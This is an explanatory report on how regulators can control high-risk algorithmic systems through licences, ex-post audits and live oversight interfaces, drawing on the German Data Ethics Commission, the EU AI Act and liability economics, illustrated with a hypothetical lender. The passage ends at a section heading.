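# Audits, licences and continuous oversight of high-risk algorithmic systems

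## Three ways of controlling a high-risk algorithm

An algorithmic system is software that makes decisions or influences people's decisions, together with its data and the people who build and use it. Employers use such systems to sort CVs, schools to score exams, and banks to decide who gets a loan. Some can seriously harm people's safety, rights or livelihood when they go wrong or someone misuses them. Lawmakers tend to class these as high-risk and have a public authority, the regulator, supervise them. The duties fall on the operator, meaning the firm or public body answerable for the system.

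Regulators can check a system at different times. A licence is permission that the regulator must grant before anyone may lawfully use the system, so the check comes first. An ex-post audit examines a system already in use, against stated criteria and over a stated period. Under always-on oversight, the regulator can observe or query the system at any moment while it runs. It does this through a live interface, a technical connection that sends records to the regulator or test cases to the system. In 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission placed all three on a single scale, according to how much harm a system could do.

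### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender uses a scoring system to decide 1,000 loan applications a day, 700 from people in group A and 300 from people in group B. When the system works properly, it approves 60% of each group, or 420 people in group A and 180 in group B. The example treats equal approval rates as correct because it assumes that the same share of people in each group would repay. For a real lender, that assumption would be the main point of dispute.

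If the law requires a licence, the lender must apply for one before its system decides any real loan applications. The regulator's staff read the documentation, perhaps run the system on old applications, and then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Because they act before the system is in use, they can learn only how it behaves in tests.

An audit examines real decisions after applicants have received them. Auditors, who may be the regulator's own staff or an outside firm, check the system's decisions over a period, such as the past year, against a criterion, such as equal approval rates for equally creditworthy people.

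Under continuous oversight, the lender builds and maintains a live interface that lets the regulator inspect the day's decisions or submit a fictitious applicant at any time. The interface runs day and night, but the officials who might check it don't work overnight.

Suppose that a broken data feed cuts group B's approval rate from 60% to 45%. The system approves 135 people in that group each day instead of 180, so it wrongly refuses 45 people a day. A licence granted months earlier does not help. Auditors who arrive 200 days later can find the fault, but by then the system has wrongly refused 9,000 people. A regulator with a live connection could see the drop in the first day's counts, if the records show each applicant's group and somebody checks them. If the developers had built the same flaw in from the start, a good licensing test could catch it before anyone applied, while the live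 connection would reveal it only after real people had been refused.

### The German commission's five levels

Germany's federal government appointed the commission (Datenethikkommission) on 18 July 2018 and gave it a year to propose ethical guidelines and concrete rules for data, algorithms and artificial intelligence. It delivered its Opinion, a 240-page document with 75 recommendations, on 23 October 2019. Lawyers were the largest professional group among the members, according to Marit Hansen, a computer scientist and data protection commissioner who was one of them. In *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), an article in FIfF-Kommunikation, Hansen also reports that all the members adopted the recommendations by consensus. The members included the country's main industry federation, the BDI, and its consumer federation, the vzbv.

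The Data Ethics Commission treated AI as one kind of algorithmic system and asked for rules that depend on a system's "criticality", their word for its potential for harm. Criticality depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how badly an individual could suffer, how many people the system affects and the effect on society as a whole. Likelihood depends partly on how complex the decision is, whether anyone can reverse its effects, and how much of the decision the software makes. The commissioners divided the software's role into three cases, which the lender can illustrate. If a loan officer reads the score and then makes up their own mind, the decision is "algorithm-based". If the officer formally decides but in practice has little room to depart from the score, it is "algorithm-driven". If the refusal goes out with no human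 involved, it is "algorithm-determined".

The commissioners derived five levels from these factors. The measures below come from their Opinion, and the examples come from *Germany's data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind*, which the German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published the same week as the Opinion.

| Level | Potential for harm | Example | What the level adds |
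|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | Drinks machine | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Dynamic pricing in online shops | Labelling, a published risk assessment, disclosure to regulators, ex-post controls and audits |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Personalised pricing | Approval before use, such as a licence |
| 4 | Serious | Credit scoring by a near-monopoly | Closer oversight and transparency, possibly including publication of the factors and their weights, and a live interface |
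| 5 | Untenable | Autonomous weapons | A complete or partial ban |

Hansen (2021), in *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, illustrated levels 2 to 4 with pricing: dynamic pricing, then personalised pricing, then market power. The software might hardly differ between these levels, but they differ in whether the firm singles out individuals and whether those individuals can shop elsewhere. Hansen's examples for level 1 are the drinks machine and a spam filter that somebody monitors. Hansen wrote in the earlier article that few people understand how their spam filter works, but they can still use one because suspect messages go to a folder where they can check them. The commission wanted regulators to judge software, people and procedures together in this way, not just the code.

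The invented lender therefore has no fixed place on the scale. A small lender with many competitors might sit at level 3. If every bank in the country relied on the same score, an applicant wrongly given a low score would have nowhere else to go, and the case for level 4 would be strong.

### How the measures add up

This scale ranks measures by how much they intrude on the operator. Licensing ranks above auditing, although it comes earlier in a system's life, because the operator cannot launch the system until an official agrees. Under auditing, the operator can launch first and auditors examine the system later.

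A higher level adds instruments to those required at the levels below. In the pyramid diagram that accompanies the recommendations, the measures at levels 3 and 4 are both labelled "additional". A near-monopoly in credit scoring would therefore have to label its use of the system, publish a risk assessment, disclose information to the regulator and submit to audits, all of which start at level 2. It could also need a licence and a live interface. The Data Ethics Commission recommended licences or preliminary checks for both levels 3 and 4, as a supplement to existing rules. Its co-chair Christiane Wendehorst, in the 2021 presentation *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed the instruments as ex-post control, licensing procedures and "continuous audits up to 'always on' oversight", which makes the live interface a form of continuous audit.

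The commissioners' wording is more cautious than most summaries of it. They say licensing "may be justified" at level 3 and call the live interface an "option" that regulators "may" require at level 4. AlgorithmWatch's account, by contrast, says that level 3 systems should undergo approval. The recommendation on the live interface is very short and does not specify what data would be sent, how often, or who would monitor it. The closest thing to a technical foundation is a separate recommendation that operators of sensitive applications should log the program runs of software that may cause lasting harm, and describe their data and models so that a regulator's employees can understand them.

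A more troubling problem is that the commissioners did not finish the method for assigning levels, even though the rules for each system depend on its level. They asked the legislator to develop a single set of criteria for all systems. AlgorithmWatch welcomed much of the report, especially access for journalists and researchers to socially important systems, but pointed out that there are thousands of existing systems and that several might fall between categories. The commission thought that different parts of services such as Facebook and YouTube could belong anywhere from level 1 to level 4, and it suggested licensing these services like broadcasters, which must regularly renew their licences. AlgorithmWatch also saw a loophole at level 5, the top of the scale, where a ban may be partial. An operator could add a human who approves the output without checking it, present the system as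 no longer fully automated, and keep using it.

### Industry and consumer groups respond

Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, replied in April 2020 with its *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*. It praised much of what the commission wrote about data, including its rejection of "data ownership", and supported better resources for data protection authorities. It was much harsher on the commission's treatment of algorithms. Bitkom argued that the commission treated the technology itself as risky, when the risk depends on where and how people use it. Germany would not build trust in digital products, it said, by attributing a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine. Bitkom said this approach would lead to over-regulation and useless paperwork, and would conflict with the government's own strategy of promoting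 AI.

Bitkom's complaint describes the five levels unfairly. The drinks machine is the standard example of level 1, for which the commission wanted no special measures, and context is what moves a pricing system from level 2 to level 4. Bitkom would have had a better case if it had complained about the work of classifying systems. Somebody has to establish that a system belongs on level 1 before its operator can stop worrying about it, and because the criteria were unfinished, no firm could be sure which level its systems belonged on. Bitkom did cite evidence that firms found existing rules hard to follow. In its own survey, 95% of companies considered the EU's data protection law impossible to implement in full.

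The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), by contrast, supported the Data Ethics Commission's proposals. vzbv's *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019) turned them into demands on the European legislator, on the ground that algorithmic decisions increasingly influence people's choices, their autonomy and their chances of taking part in society. vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021) assessed how far the German government and the European Commission had put individual recommendations into practice. The federation's support is hardly independent evidence, since it had sat on the Data Ethics Commission and was defending its own work. But the BDI had also been a member, and it had agreed to the scheme that Bitkom attacked.

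### What became of the scheme in European law

The German commissioners had wanted their scheme to become an EU regulation covering algorithmic systems in every sector. In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act, with its own pyramid of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels: unacceptable risk (which is banned), high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. The Act therefore has two levels between minimal risk and a ban, one fewer than the German scheme.

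Wendehorst compared the two schemes that year. Her first reaction was largely positive because the proposal had a broad definition of AI, rules based on risk, and a role for each sector's supervisors. But she warned that a similar pyramid in similar colours should not distract from "very important differences". Among these she listed a lack of individual rights for people affected by a decision, and no duty to explain the decision to them. For licensing, the most important difference is who checks the product. The Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk product meets the legal requirements, before the product goes on sale. The proposal made an outside assessor mandatory only where product safety law already required one, or for biometric techniques under certain conditions. Wendehorst asked on the slide whether this was appropriate.

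On the German scale, the invented lender's system could have needed permission from an authority, whereas under the 2021 proposal the company that built the system would have checked its own product. The proposal's requirements for high-risk systems, as Wendehorst set them out, include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and the keeping of logs, but not the live interface through which a regulator could have watched the system.

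The Act is simpler to apply in one respect, because it lists high-risk uses by name. The European Commission gives the example of credit scoring that can deny people a loan. A lender does not have to work out its market power to know whether its scoring system counts as high-risk.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Eight of its nine bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

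In July 2026 the EU moved both dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. Legislators explained in its recitals, the opening paragraphs of the law, that technical standards, national authorities and assessment procedures had all been late, and that together these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The National Law Review notes that credit assessment is a stand-alone use, so the earlier date applies to the invented lender.

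## Deciding what must be verified and choosing an instrument

A regulator can choose more easily between a licence, an audit and a live interface after deciding which claim about the system needs checking. Classing the hypothetical lender's system as high-risk does not settle that. An official who wants to know whether the system is fair may find different answers in the developers' paperwork, a test on old applications and last month's refusals, and those answers may all be correct.

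### Five claims about one system

The lender could make any of these claims:

1. The people who built and run the system followed a sound process.
2. The system behaves well on test data.
3. The version in use is the one that the regulator approved.
4. The system behaves well on real cases.
5. People are better off, or at least no worse off, because of it.

A careful team, a good model, use of the approved version, reliable operation and good outcomes are separate things to verify, and none of them guarantees the next. A careful team can build a bad model, and an update can replace a model that passed its tests with a different one. The approved version can go wrong when a data feed breaks. Even a score that predicts repayment very well can leave borrowers worse off if the lender uses it to find people who will repay an expensive loan by cutting back on food.

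A regulator needs the least technical knowledge when it checks a firm's process. The law professor Cary Coglianese uses the term management-based regulation for rules that require a firm to look for risks, write procedures to deal with them, train its staff and keep records. In *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023), he recommends this approach for algorithms because they vary so much and change so often, and notes that governments already use it for food safety and the security of chemical plants. Research in other fields shows that such rules can reduce risk, but the evidence on their long-term effect is weaker, and Coglianese warns that firms may come to treat them as routine paperwork. The AI Act's conformity assessment has a related weakness where providers check their own products. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) points out that adding documents to a process the provider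 controls need not add any independent verification.

Tests give firmer evidence, but about a narrower question. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that tests before release give only a limited view of how a system behaves in use, where the data shift and users adapt. Firms can also game the tests. One of the paper's examples is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Comparing the software tested in the laboratory with the software used on the road would not have exposed this, because they were the same.

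To judge real cases, a regulator needs a criterion and a way of knowing which decisions were right. In the dispute over COMPAS, for example, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the two sides used different criteria. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing tool confirmed both claims.

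It can take years to find out which decisions were right. The lender learns whether a two-year loan was a good idea when the two years are up, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A live connection shows decisions at once, but it can't show repayments that haven't happened yet.

The claim about people's welfare is the hardest to check, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system. The lender could make this comparison by introducing the system in some branches before others and following applicants at both groups of branches.

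| Claim | Licence | Ex-post audit | Live interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound process | Yes, from documents and interviews, up to launch | Yes, including whether staff kept to it | Hardly |
| Good behaviour on test data | Yes | Yes, by repeating the tests | Yes, if it accepts test cases |
| Approved version in use | No, but it fixes the version to compare against | On the day of the visit; earlier only if the logs are reliable | Yes, if the regulator can trust the version it reports |
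| Good behaviour on real cases | No | Yes, for the audited period, where the right answers are known | Decisions at once; accuracy only when the right answers arrive |
| People better or worse off | No | Sometimes, with a comparison group | No, though its records can feed a study |

### Acting before harm or after it

A government could let operators launch systems without advance checks and make them pay for any harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) compares liability, where courts make an injurer pay, with safety rules that apply whether or not anyone is harmed. In its analysis, the choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

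For the invented lender, these factors favour different instruments. The lender knows its own model better than any official does, which favours letting it choose its own precautions and holding it liable for mistakes. But a regulator that sees records from twenty lenders might notice a fault in a shared data source before any of them does. A large bank could compensate everyone it wrongly refused, while a start-up that sells its score to thirty lenders probably could not. Running costs favour liability, because courts act only when someone claims harm, whereas licensing officials must examine harmless systems too.

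The chance of escaping a lawsuit matters most here. An applicant sees a refusal letter, not the approval rate for group B, so they have no reason to suspect a fault. European product liability law offers limited help. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* explains that the EU's revised directive covers software, but a claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the law covers, and that the defect caused the damage. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some claims easier to prove, but the EU withdrew it.

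In a companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the argument takes mathematical form. An operator spends an amount *x* on care, and more care lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x* + *p(x)* × *h*.

An operator who has only lawsuits to fear minimises something else:

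*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

Here *q* is the probability that the victims sue and *y* is the value of the operator's assets. The term min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because the operator can't pay more than it owns. If *q* is below 1, or the harm exceeds the assets, the operator takes too little care. This is the familiar formula for deterrence, the probability of detection times the penalty, with the penalty capped at the operator's assets.

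Suppose the lender's system will certainly develop a fault that does €2 million of harm unless the lender spends €300,000 on a safeguard. There is a one-in-four chance that anyone sues, and the lender has only €1 million. Without the safeguard, it expects to pay a quarter of €1 million, or €250,000, which is an eighth of the harm. It would therefore turn the safeguard down. A court could try to make up for the low chance of a lawsuit by multiplying the damages by four, to €8 million, but the lender could still pay only €1 million.

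Audits and live interfaces raise *q* by making it more likely that somebody discovers the fault and can prove it. Even if they raised *q* to 1, this lender would expect to pay for only half the harm. A licence doesn't depend on lawsuits or on the lender's assets. Its weakness in Shavell's model is that regulators who cannot tell risky operators from safe ones must set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safe ones and too lax for the risky ones.

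Shavell usually recommends combining regulation with liability. If lawsuits still have some force, the regulator can set a lower standard than regulation alone would require, and fear of liability leads riskier operators to exceed it. If lawsuits have almost no force, adding them to regulation achieves nothing. If victims always sue and operators can always pay, regulation is unnecessary. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which proposes building AI systems that obey the law, similarly concludes that a mixture of checks before and after release is likely to work best, because liability would often fall short where violations are hard to detect, and because firms may arrange their affairs so that they have little to lose.

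Another argument for early checks starts from the interests of firms. If courts make mistakes, even a careful firm may lose a lawsuit, and that risk can deter it from launching something useful. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that society can then benefit from assessing in advance how risky firms are and setting safety standards accordingly. Firms that comply would face lower penalties or, in some situations, no liability. An applicant whom a lender's system wrongly refuses is worse off under this arrangement unless the early check is good, because the licence would also protect the lender from the applicant's claim.

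### Rules for the training, the model and the outcome

Shavell was writing about accidents in general. A trained model is a mathematical object, so a regulator or anyone else with access can test it before it is used. Human decision-making usually can't be tested this way, because a loan officer's way of deciding, for example, is not written down in full anywhere. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) builds its account of regulation around this opportunity to test algorithms in advance.

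Rules for algorithmic systems can apply at three stages. Rules set before training ("ex-ante") limit what developers may do with any data, for instance by forbidding them to use an applicant's race. Rules for the trained model ("ex-interim") concern the particular model that training produced, and a regulator can apply them before anyone uses it. Rules for outcomes ("ex-post") concern what happened to real people.

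When to check a rule is a separate choice. Officials might look for a forbidden input only after the lender's decisions turn out to differ sharply between groups. Article 79 of the AI Act lets authorities examine a system already in use for compliance with duties from any stage of its development. American discrimination law often works similarly. A gap between groups triggers the case, and the court then asks whether the employer had a business justification for the method that produced the gap.

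Gillis and colleagues compare the options with a numerical example. A lender chooses between a risky model that lends to many people and a conservative one that lends only to very safe borrowers. The example also includes an imprecise model that nobody wants. The lender earns more from the risky model whether the economy turns out well (6 versus 4) or badly (2 versus 1), so it always prefers that model. The regulator values the risky model at 5 in good times and −1 in bad times, when marginal borrowers can't repay, and the conservative model at 2 either way.

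In one case out of four, the training data show that bad times are certain. After this warning, the regulator wants the conservative model. Without it, good times have a two-thirds chance, and the regulator wants the risky model because its value to the regulator is ⅔ × 5 − ⅓ × 1 = 3, compared with 2 for the conservative model. In the table, *c* is the cost of inspecting the model once.

| Regime | What the lender does | Value to the regulator | Lender's profit |
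|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always uses the risky model | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky model before training | Always uses the conservative model | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty for bad outcomes | Always uses the conservative model | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection of every model before use | Heeds the warning | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | Heeds the warning | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

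The penalty for bad outcomes fails because outcomes depend on luck as well as on the quality of the lender's choice. After encouraging data, the risky model is the right choice, but it still ends badly one time in three. When it does, the lender pays the same penalty whether it ignored a warning or never had one. In the example, the penalty turns the lender's profit from a bad outcome into a loss of 6. The risky model then earns an average of 2 after encouraging data, compared with 3 for the conservative model, so the lender chooses the conservative model even though the regulator wants it to use the risky one.

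The same problem arises with the 1,000 daily applications. Suppose that a large factory closes in a town where many people in group B live, and some of them apply for loans after losing their wages. Group B's approval rate falls from 60% to 55%, although the model treats each applicant as before. A broken data feed could cause the same drop. No one can tell from the approval rates alone which of these happened, but an inspector who can see the inputs and rerun the model could probably find out.

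The case for inspection is weaker than it appears from the table, because it depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that the lender would heed the warning if a lighter penalty left it with a profit of zero. On their figures, any penalty that leaves the lender with a profit between −3 and 1 would work, and the regulator would get the full 2.75 without inspecting. Inspection is therefore worthwhile when officials do not know the right penalty or cannot impose it, which is probably the normal situation.

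Inspection can cost more than counting outcomes because officials may need the training data as well as the model, and staff who can understand both. The model may be too complex for them to understand fully, or the firm may withhold details to protect trade secrets or personal data. Officials then depend on a simplified description, which must capture the differences relevant to the dispute. In the example, the dispute is about risky and conservative lending, so a description that only separates the imprecise model from the other two is useless. Gillis and colleagues discuss two ways to simplify. An "explainer" shows how the model responds to a few chosen variables, and a stress test runs it on selected cases, much as bank supervisors test a bank against a hypothetical recession.

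Waiting for a bad outcome before inspecting cuts the expected cost to *c*/4, because encouraging data are followed by a bad outcome in a quarter of all cases (¾ × ⅓). Inspecting every model beats having no rule only if *c* is below 0.75, while inspecting after bad outcomes is worthwhile for *c* up to 3. But because the threat of inspection makes the lender behave, each inspection will clear it. The regulator must keep paying for inspections that find nothing, or the threat loses its force, and an agency short of money will be tempted to stop.

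Gillis and colleagues also say when the other stages are enough. Judging outcomes can be sufficient if real applicants closely resemble the training data and penalties are effective. When conditions in use are hard to predict, the regulator needs rules for the model itself, and it should enforce them before launch if it has little power to punish afterwards. Bans on inputs suit cases where inspection is very expensive or the concern is the input itself. They are easy to check but easy to get round, because a combination of permitted variables can stand in for the forbidden one.

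### What delay costs

That model has a single launch with a single outcome, so no harm builds up while the regulator waits. When a system decides 1,000 applications a day, most of the harm can happen during the wait.

Return to the broken feed, and suppose it cuts group B's approval rate from 60% to 55%. This is a milder fault than the earlier fall to 45%. Of the 300 people in group B who apply each day, the system now approves 165 instead of 180. The number of extra refusals is

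300 applicants × 5% × days until detection = 15 × days until detection.

If auditors come once a year and the fault began on a random date, they find it after about 182 days on average, when the system has wrongly refused about 2,730 people. That number could be close to zero if the fault began the day before the audit, or almost 5,500 if it began the day after the previous one. A regulator that detects the fault in ten days limits the wrongful refusals to 150. Ten days is more realistic than one because the daily count varies enough by chance to hide a drop of this size.

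These figures support frequent checks more strongly than a permanent connection. Quarterly audits would find the fault after about 46 days on average, with some 680 extra refusals. If the fault is visible in the approval counts, checking them monthly would find it after about 15 days, with roughly 230 extra refusals. A spreadsheet that the lender emails once a month would then achieve about 97% of the improvement from yearly audits to ten-day detection. To justify its cost to the lender and the regulator, the live interface would have to be worth it for the remaining 80 people, or for things a spreadsheet can't do, such as accepting test cases.

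The calculation also overstates how well the yearly audit works, because it assumes that the auditors recognise the fault when they arrive. Many would compare the two groups using the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for spotting discrimination, which treats a group's approval rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's. Here the ratio is 55 to 60, or 92%, so the lender passes. Averaging over the whole year would hide the fault further, since the early months were normal. Auditors would have to plot the rate over time to see the drop.

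### A procedure for choosing

A regulator can work through four questions in order.

1. Can anyone undo the harm? If not, check the system before use. A lender can invite wrongly refused applicants back, but a hospital cannot take back a fatal dose. For irreversible harm, even detection within a day comes too late for the first victims.
2. Will the people affected notice an error? If they will, and can prove it, complaints and lawsuits do much of the work and occasional audits may be enough. If they won't, somebody else has to look at the decisions on a fixed schedule.
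3. How fast do the system and its surroundings change? The interval between checks should be short compared with the time in which a fault could do serious damage. Where a month is too long, the regulator has a case for a live interface.
4. How many operators are there? Officials can examine three systems individually. With three thousand, they will have to rely mostly on rules about process and on audits of a sample, unless the operators all use one supplier's model, in which case the supplier is the place to check.

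The last question comes from Coglianese's point that a regulator will almost never know enough to dictate how a large and varied set of firms should design their algorithms. It can set targets for results instead, but only if it can define them precisely and has the staff to monitor them. A regulator should use rules about process only when it can do neither, so it should not choose them for the lender's approval rates, which are easy to count.

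For the invented lender, the harm is partly reversible, applicants cannot see the errors, a data feed can break overnight and there may be hundreds of similar firms. These conditions suggest collecting monthly approval counts from every lender and inspecting a lender's model when its count falls without explanation. If all the lenders bought their scores from one company, the regulator could license that company's model and connect to it directly. This matches the German commission's view that a near-monopoly in credit scoring deserves the closest supervision.

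The procedure gives no clear answer when harm is irreversible and the system changes quickly. Suppose a hospital's dosing software retrains itself every week. Under the first question, the software needs approval before use, but that approval is out of date within days. The regulator can forbid updates, leaving patients dependent on a model that fits them less well each year. Or it can permit updates within limits and accept that some patients will receive doses from a version no official has examined.

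It also fails when the regulator cannot see the errors any better than the victims can. A child protection agency that uses software to decide which reports to investigate will learn little about the reports it sets aside. A live interface would show every decision but not which children were in danger. To find out, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of the reports that the software ranked lowest, which would take investigators away from the families it ranked highest.

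## Licensing a system before it is used

To license the invented lender's system, officials must decide on the strength of documents and tests alone.

### From application to decision

The first step is to settle what the licence covers. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, collect American proposals that differ on whether to license large companies, the people who build models, the training of a model, or its release. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a narrower licence that would cover one model, together with its data, permitted actions, human supervisors and off switch, for one use in one jurisdiction. Permission to score personal loans in Germany would not cover mortgages in Spain. The scheme is one engineer's proposal and is not in force, but the paper sets out the remaining steps in useful detail.

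The applicant then submits a file. Guha and colleagues describe a vaccine file as covering the product, the manufacturer, the laboratory and clinical studies and the draft label. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may also inspect the manufacturer. A lender's file would describe the model and its training data, report test results and security measures, and include a monitoring plan. Saparning would compute a digital fingerprint of every document, so that nobody could later swap one for a better version undetected. The fingerprints would not show whether a test report was false when it was submitted.

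Tests come next, and the regulator has to fix the pass mark before seeing the results. For dangerous uses, Saparning also requires the bottom of the confidence interval to clear the pass mark, so the size of the test matters a great deal. Suppose the regulator requires the lender's model to approve at least 57% of applicants in group B, and the model's true rate is 60%. A test on 400 old applications that finds exactly 60% has a 95% interval from about 55% to 65%, so a sound model fails. With 1,600 applications, the interval runs from 57.6% to 62.4%, and the model passes.

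In Saparning's scheme, a system gets five scores from 0 to 100: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Each score must reach its own threshold, so excellent logs cannot make up for a missing off switch. (The formula mistakenly requires a high risk score, though it defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. Presumably the scale is meant to run the other way.) The regulator can attach conditions to an approval, such as fuller logs or a human who can veto the software. The certificate has an expiry date, and the regulator can withdraw it earlier.

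The last step is publication. Saparning calls for a certificate that insurers, buyers and other regulators can look up. A few regulators involve the public earlier. Guha and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which lets people submit comments or take part in hearings before it licenses a reactor.

### Unlawful until the provider proves otherwise

Firms can now launch most algorithmic systems before having to answer questions about them. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose reversing this order in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), under what they call "unlawfulness by default". A developer would first assess the risks of its own system. If they were high, the system would be unlawful until a strict authority, such as a data protection agency, approved it. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023)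 develops the proposal more fully and takes its definition of high risk from the draft AI Act.

The provider, the firm that builds the system, would have to prove that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. For the lender, security might mean that outsiders cannot tamper with the scores, and accuracy that the scores predict repayment. Non-discrimination would mean equal treatment of groups A and B by some measure. Correctability would mean that an applicant with a wrong entry in their credit file can have both the entry and the decision corrected.

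Appropriateness is the least technical requirement and perhaps the most important, because it concerns whether anyone should use the system for a given purpose. In an example from Malgieri and Pasquale, researchers found that Bing users who searched extensively for information about Parkinson's disease had tremors in their mouse movements that no human observer could have noticed. A licensing authority could let a health care provider use a model based on this finding for early diagnosis, but refuse the same model to a firm that wanted to discriminate against people who might be ill.

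The proposal also changes who loses when the evidence is poor. Today, the lender can launch its model even if it has too few records to show how the model treats group B, and a regulator would have to prove discrimination later. The proposal would reverse the burden of proof, so the lender would have to wait.

Malgieri and Pasquale favour acting early because of the familiar weaknesses of lawsuits and fines and, more originally, because people come to depend on a product. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but many people had come to rely on the chatbots and reacted with distress. Once a product has a large following, a regulator may do harm by banning it as well as by leaving it alone. Malgieri and Pasquale don't expect licences to replace audits and lawsuits. A firm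 can promise to meet a standard and then abandon it, so they would add continuing audits or regular renewals.

### Whether a government could run such a scheme

Guha and colleagues are sceptical of licensing. Tests before release work best when they resemble the way people will use a product, as crash tests resemble common accidents. But the developers of a general-purpose model can't foresee all its uses, so a regulator has no obvious test to set. This is a serious objection to licensing general-purpose models, but it applies much less to Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal to license listed uses such as credit scoring, where the system's purpose is known. Even then, the choice of test can mislead. Guha and colleagues cite the argument that crash-test dummies modelled on male bodies may help to explain why women fare worse in real crashes.

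Developers often change a licensed model to fix faults or keep up with new data, and the regulator must decide which changes are large enough to need a new application. The FDA has begun to approve some future changes in advance.

Licensing also requires officials to write criteria, read applications, watch for violations and handle renewals, and governments struggle to hire people who can do this. Drug reviews give some idea of the pressure on reviewers. The FDA's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, but researchers suspect that part of the gain came from accepting weaker evidence. Guha and colleagues also doubt that a single AI agency could match the expertise of existing regulators for medicine or finance. A government could address this by leaving banks' scoring systems to the bank supervisor.

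Licensing is easier to evade with some systems than with others. Anyone with modest equipment can run a capable model, and a developer can move abroad. But a lender has a registered office, a banking regulator and customers who must know its name, so it would struggle to hide an unlicensed credit-scoring system.

The two sides disagree most about competition. A start-up may not survive a year of paperwork that a large bank can afford, so a licence could protect the firms that already dominate a market. Guha and colleagues point to pharmaceuticals, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion. That figure overstates the cost of getting a licence, because it measures total investment in research and development rather than the price of getting permission.

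In reply, Malgieri and Pasquale propose exempting smaller firms at first, for example by starting with systems that affect more than a million people. Guha and colleagues' objection to a similar US Senate bill is a good answer to this proposal. OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so a rule based on the number of users would have missed it. Such a threshold also weakens the main argument for licensing, which is that it checks a system before use, because a new firm's system reaches a million people only after launch.

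Given these objections, it is hard to see how a regulator could license general-purpose models as thoroughly as Malgieri and Pasquale want. Licensing particular uses looks expensive but possible. Guha and colleagues suggest starting with regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries a product under official supervision before release, so that the firm and the regulator both learn what a sensible test would be.

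### Who assesses whom under the AI Act

Like a licence, the AI Act's conformity assessment comes before sale, but for most listed uses no official takes part. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the type of system determines who carries out the assessment.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking, welfare and most other listed uses | The provider |
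| Biometric system whose provider fully applies the EU's harmonised technical standards | The provider, or an outside body if the provider prefers |
| Biometric system for which those standards are missing or only partly applied | An outside body |
| Product already under EU safety law, such as a medical device | Whoever the product law names, often an outside body |

The outside assessors, called notified bodies, are testing organisations that national authorities have approved. A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and in most cases enters the system in an EU database. The provider does not need to wait for officials, though they may ask for the documents later.

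The invented lender's supplier would have to reduce the remaining risk in its scoring system to an "acceptable" level, but the Act gives no figure for how much inaccuracy or unequal treatment is acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to fill some of that gap. Because the EU postponed the high-risk rules, there is no record yet of how self-assessment works under them.

Malgieri and Pasquale call the draft Act a first step towards licensing and would go further. They would replace the provider's signature with a public authority's decision, add a general principle of fairness, and publish the provider's justification, or a summary of it, so that outsiders could challenge it.

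### Medical devices and the earlier device

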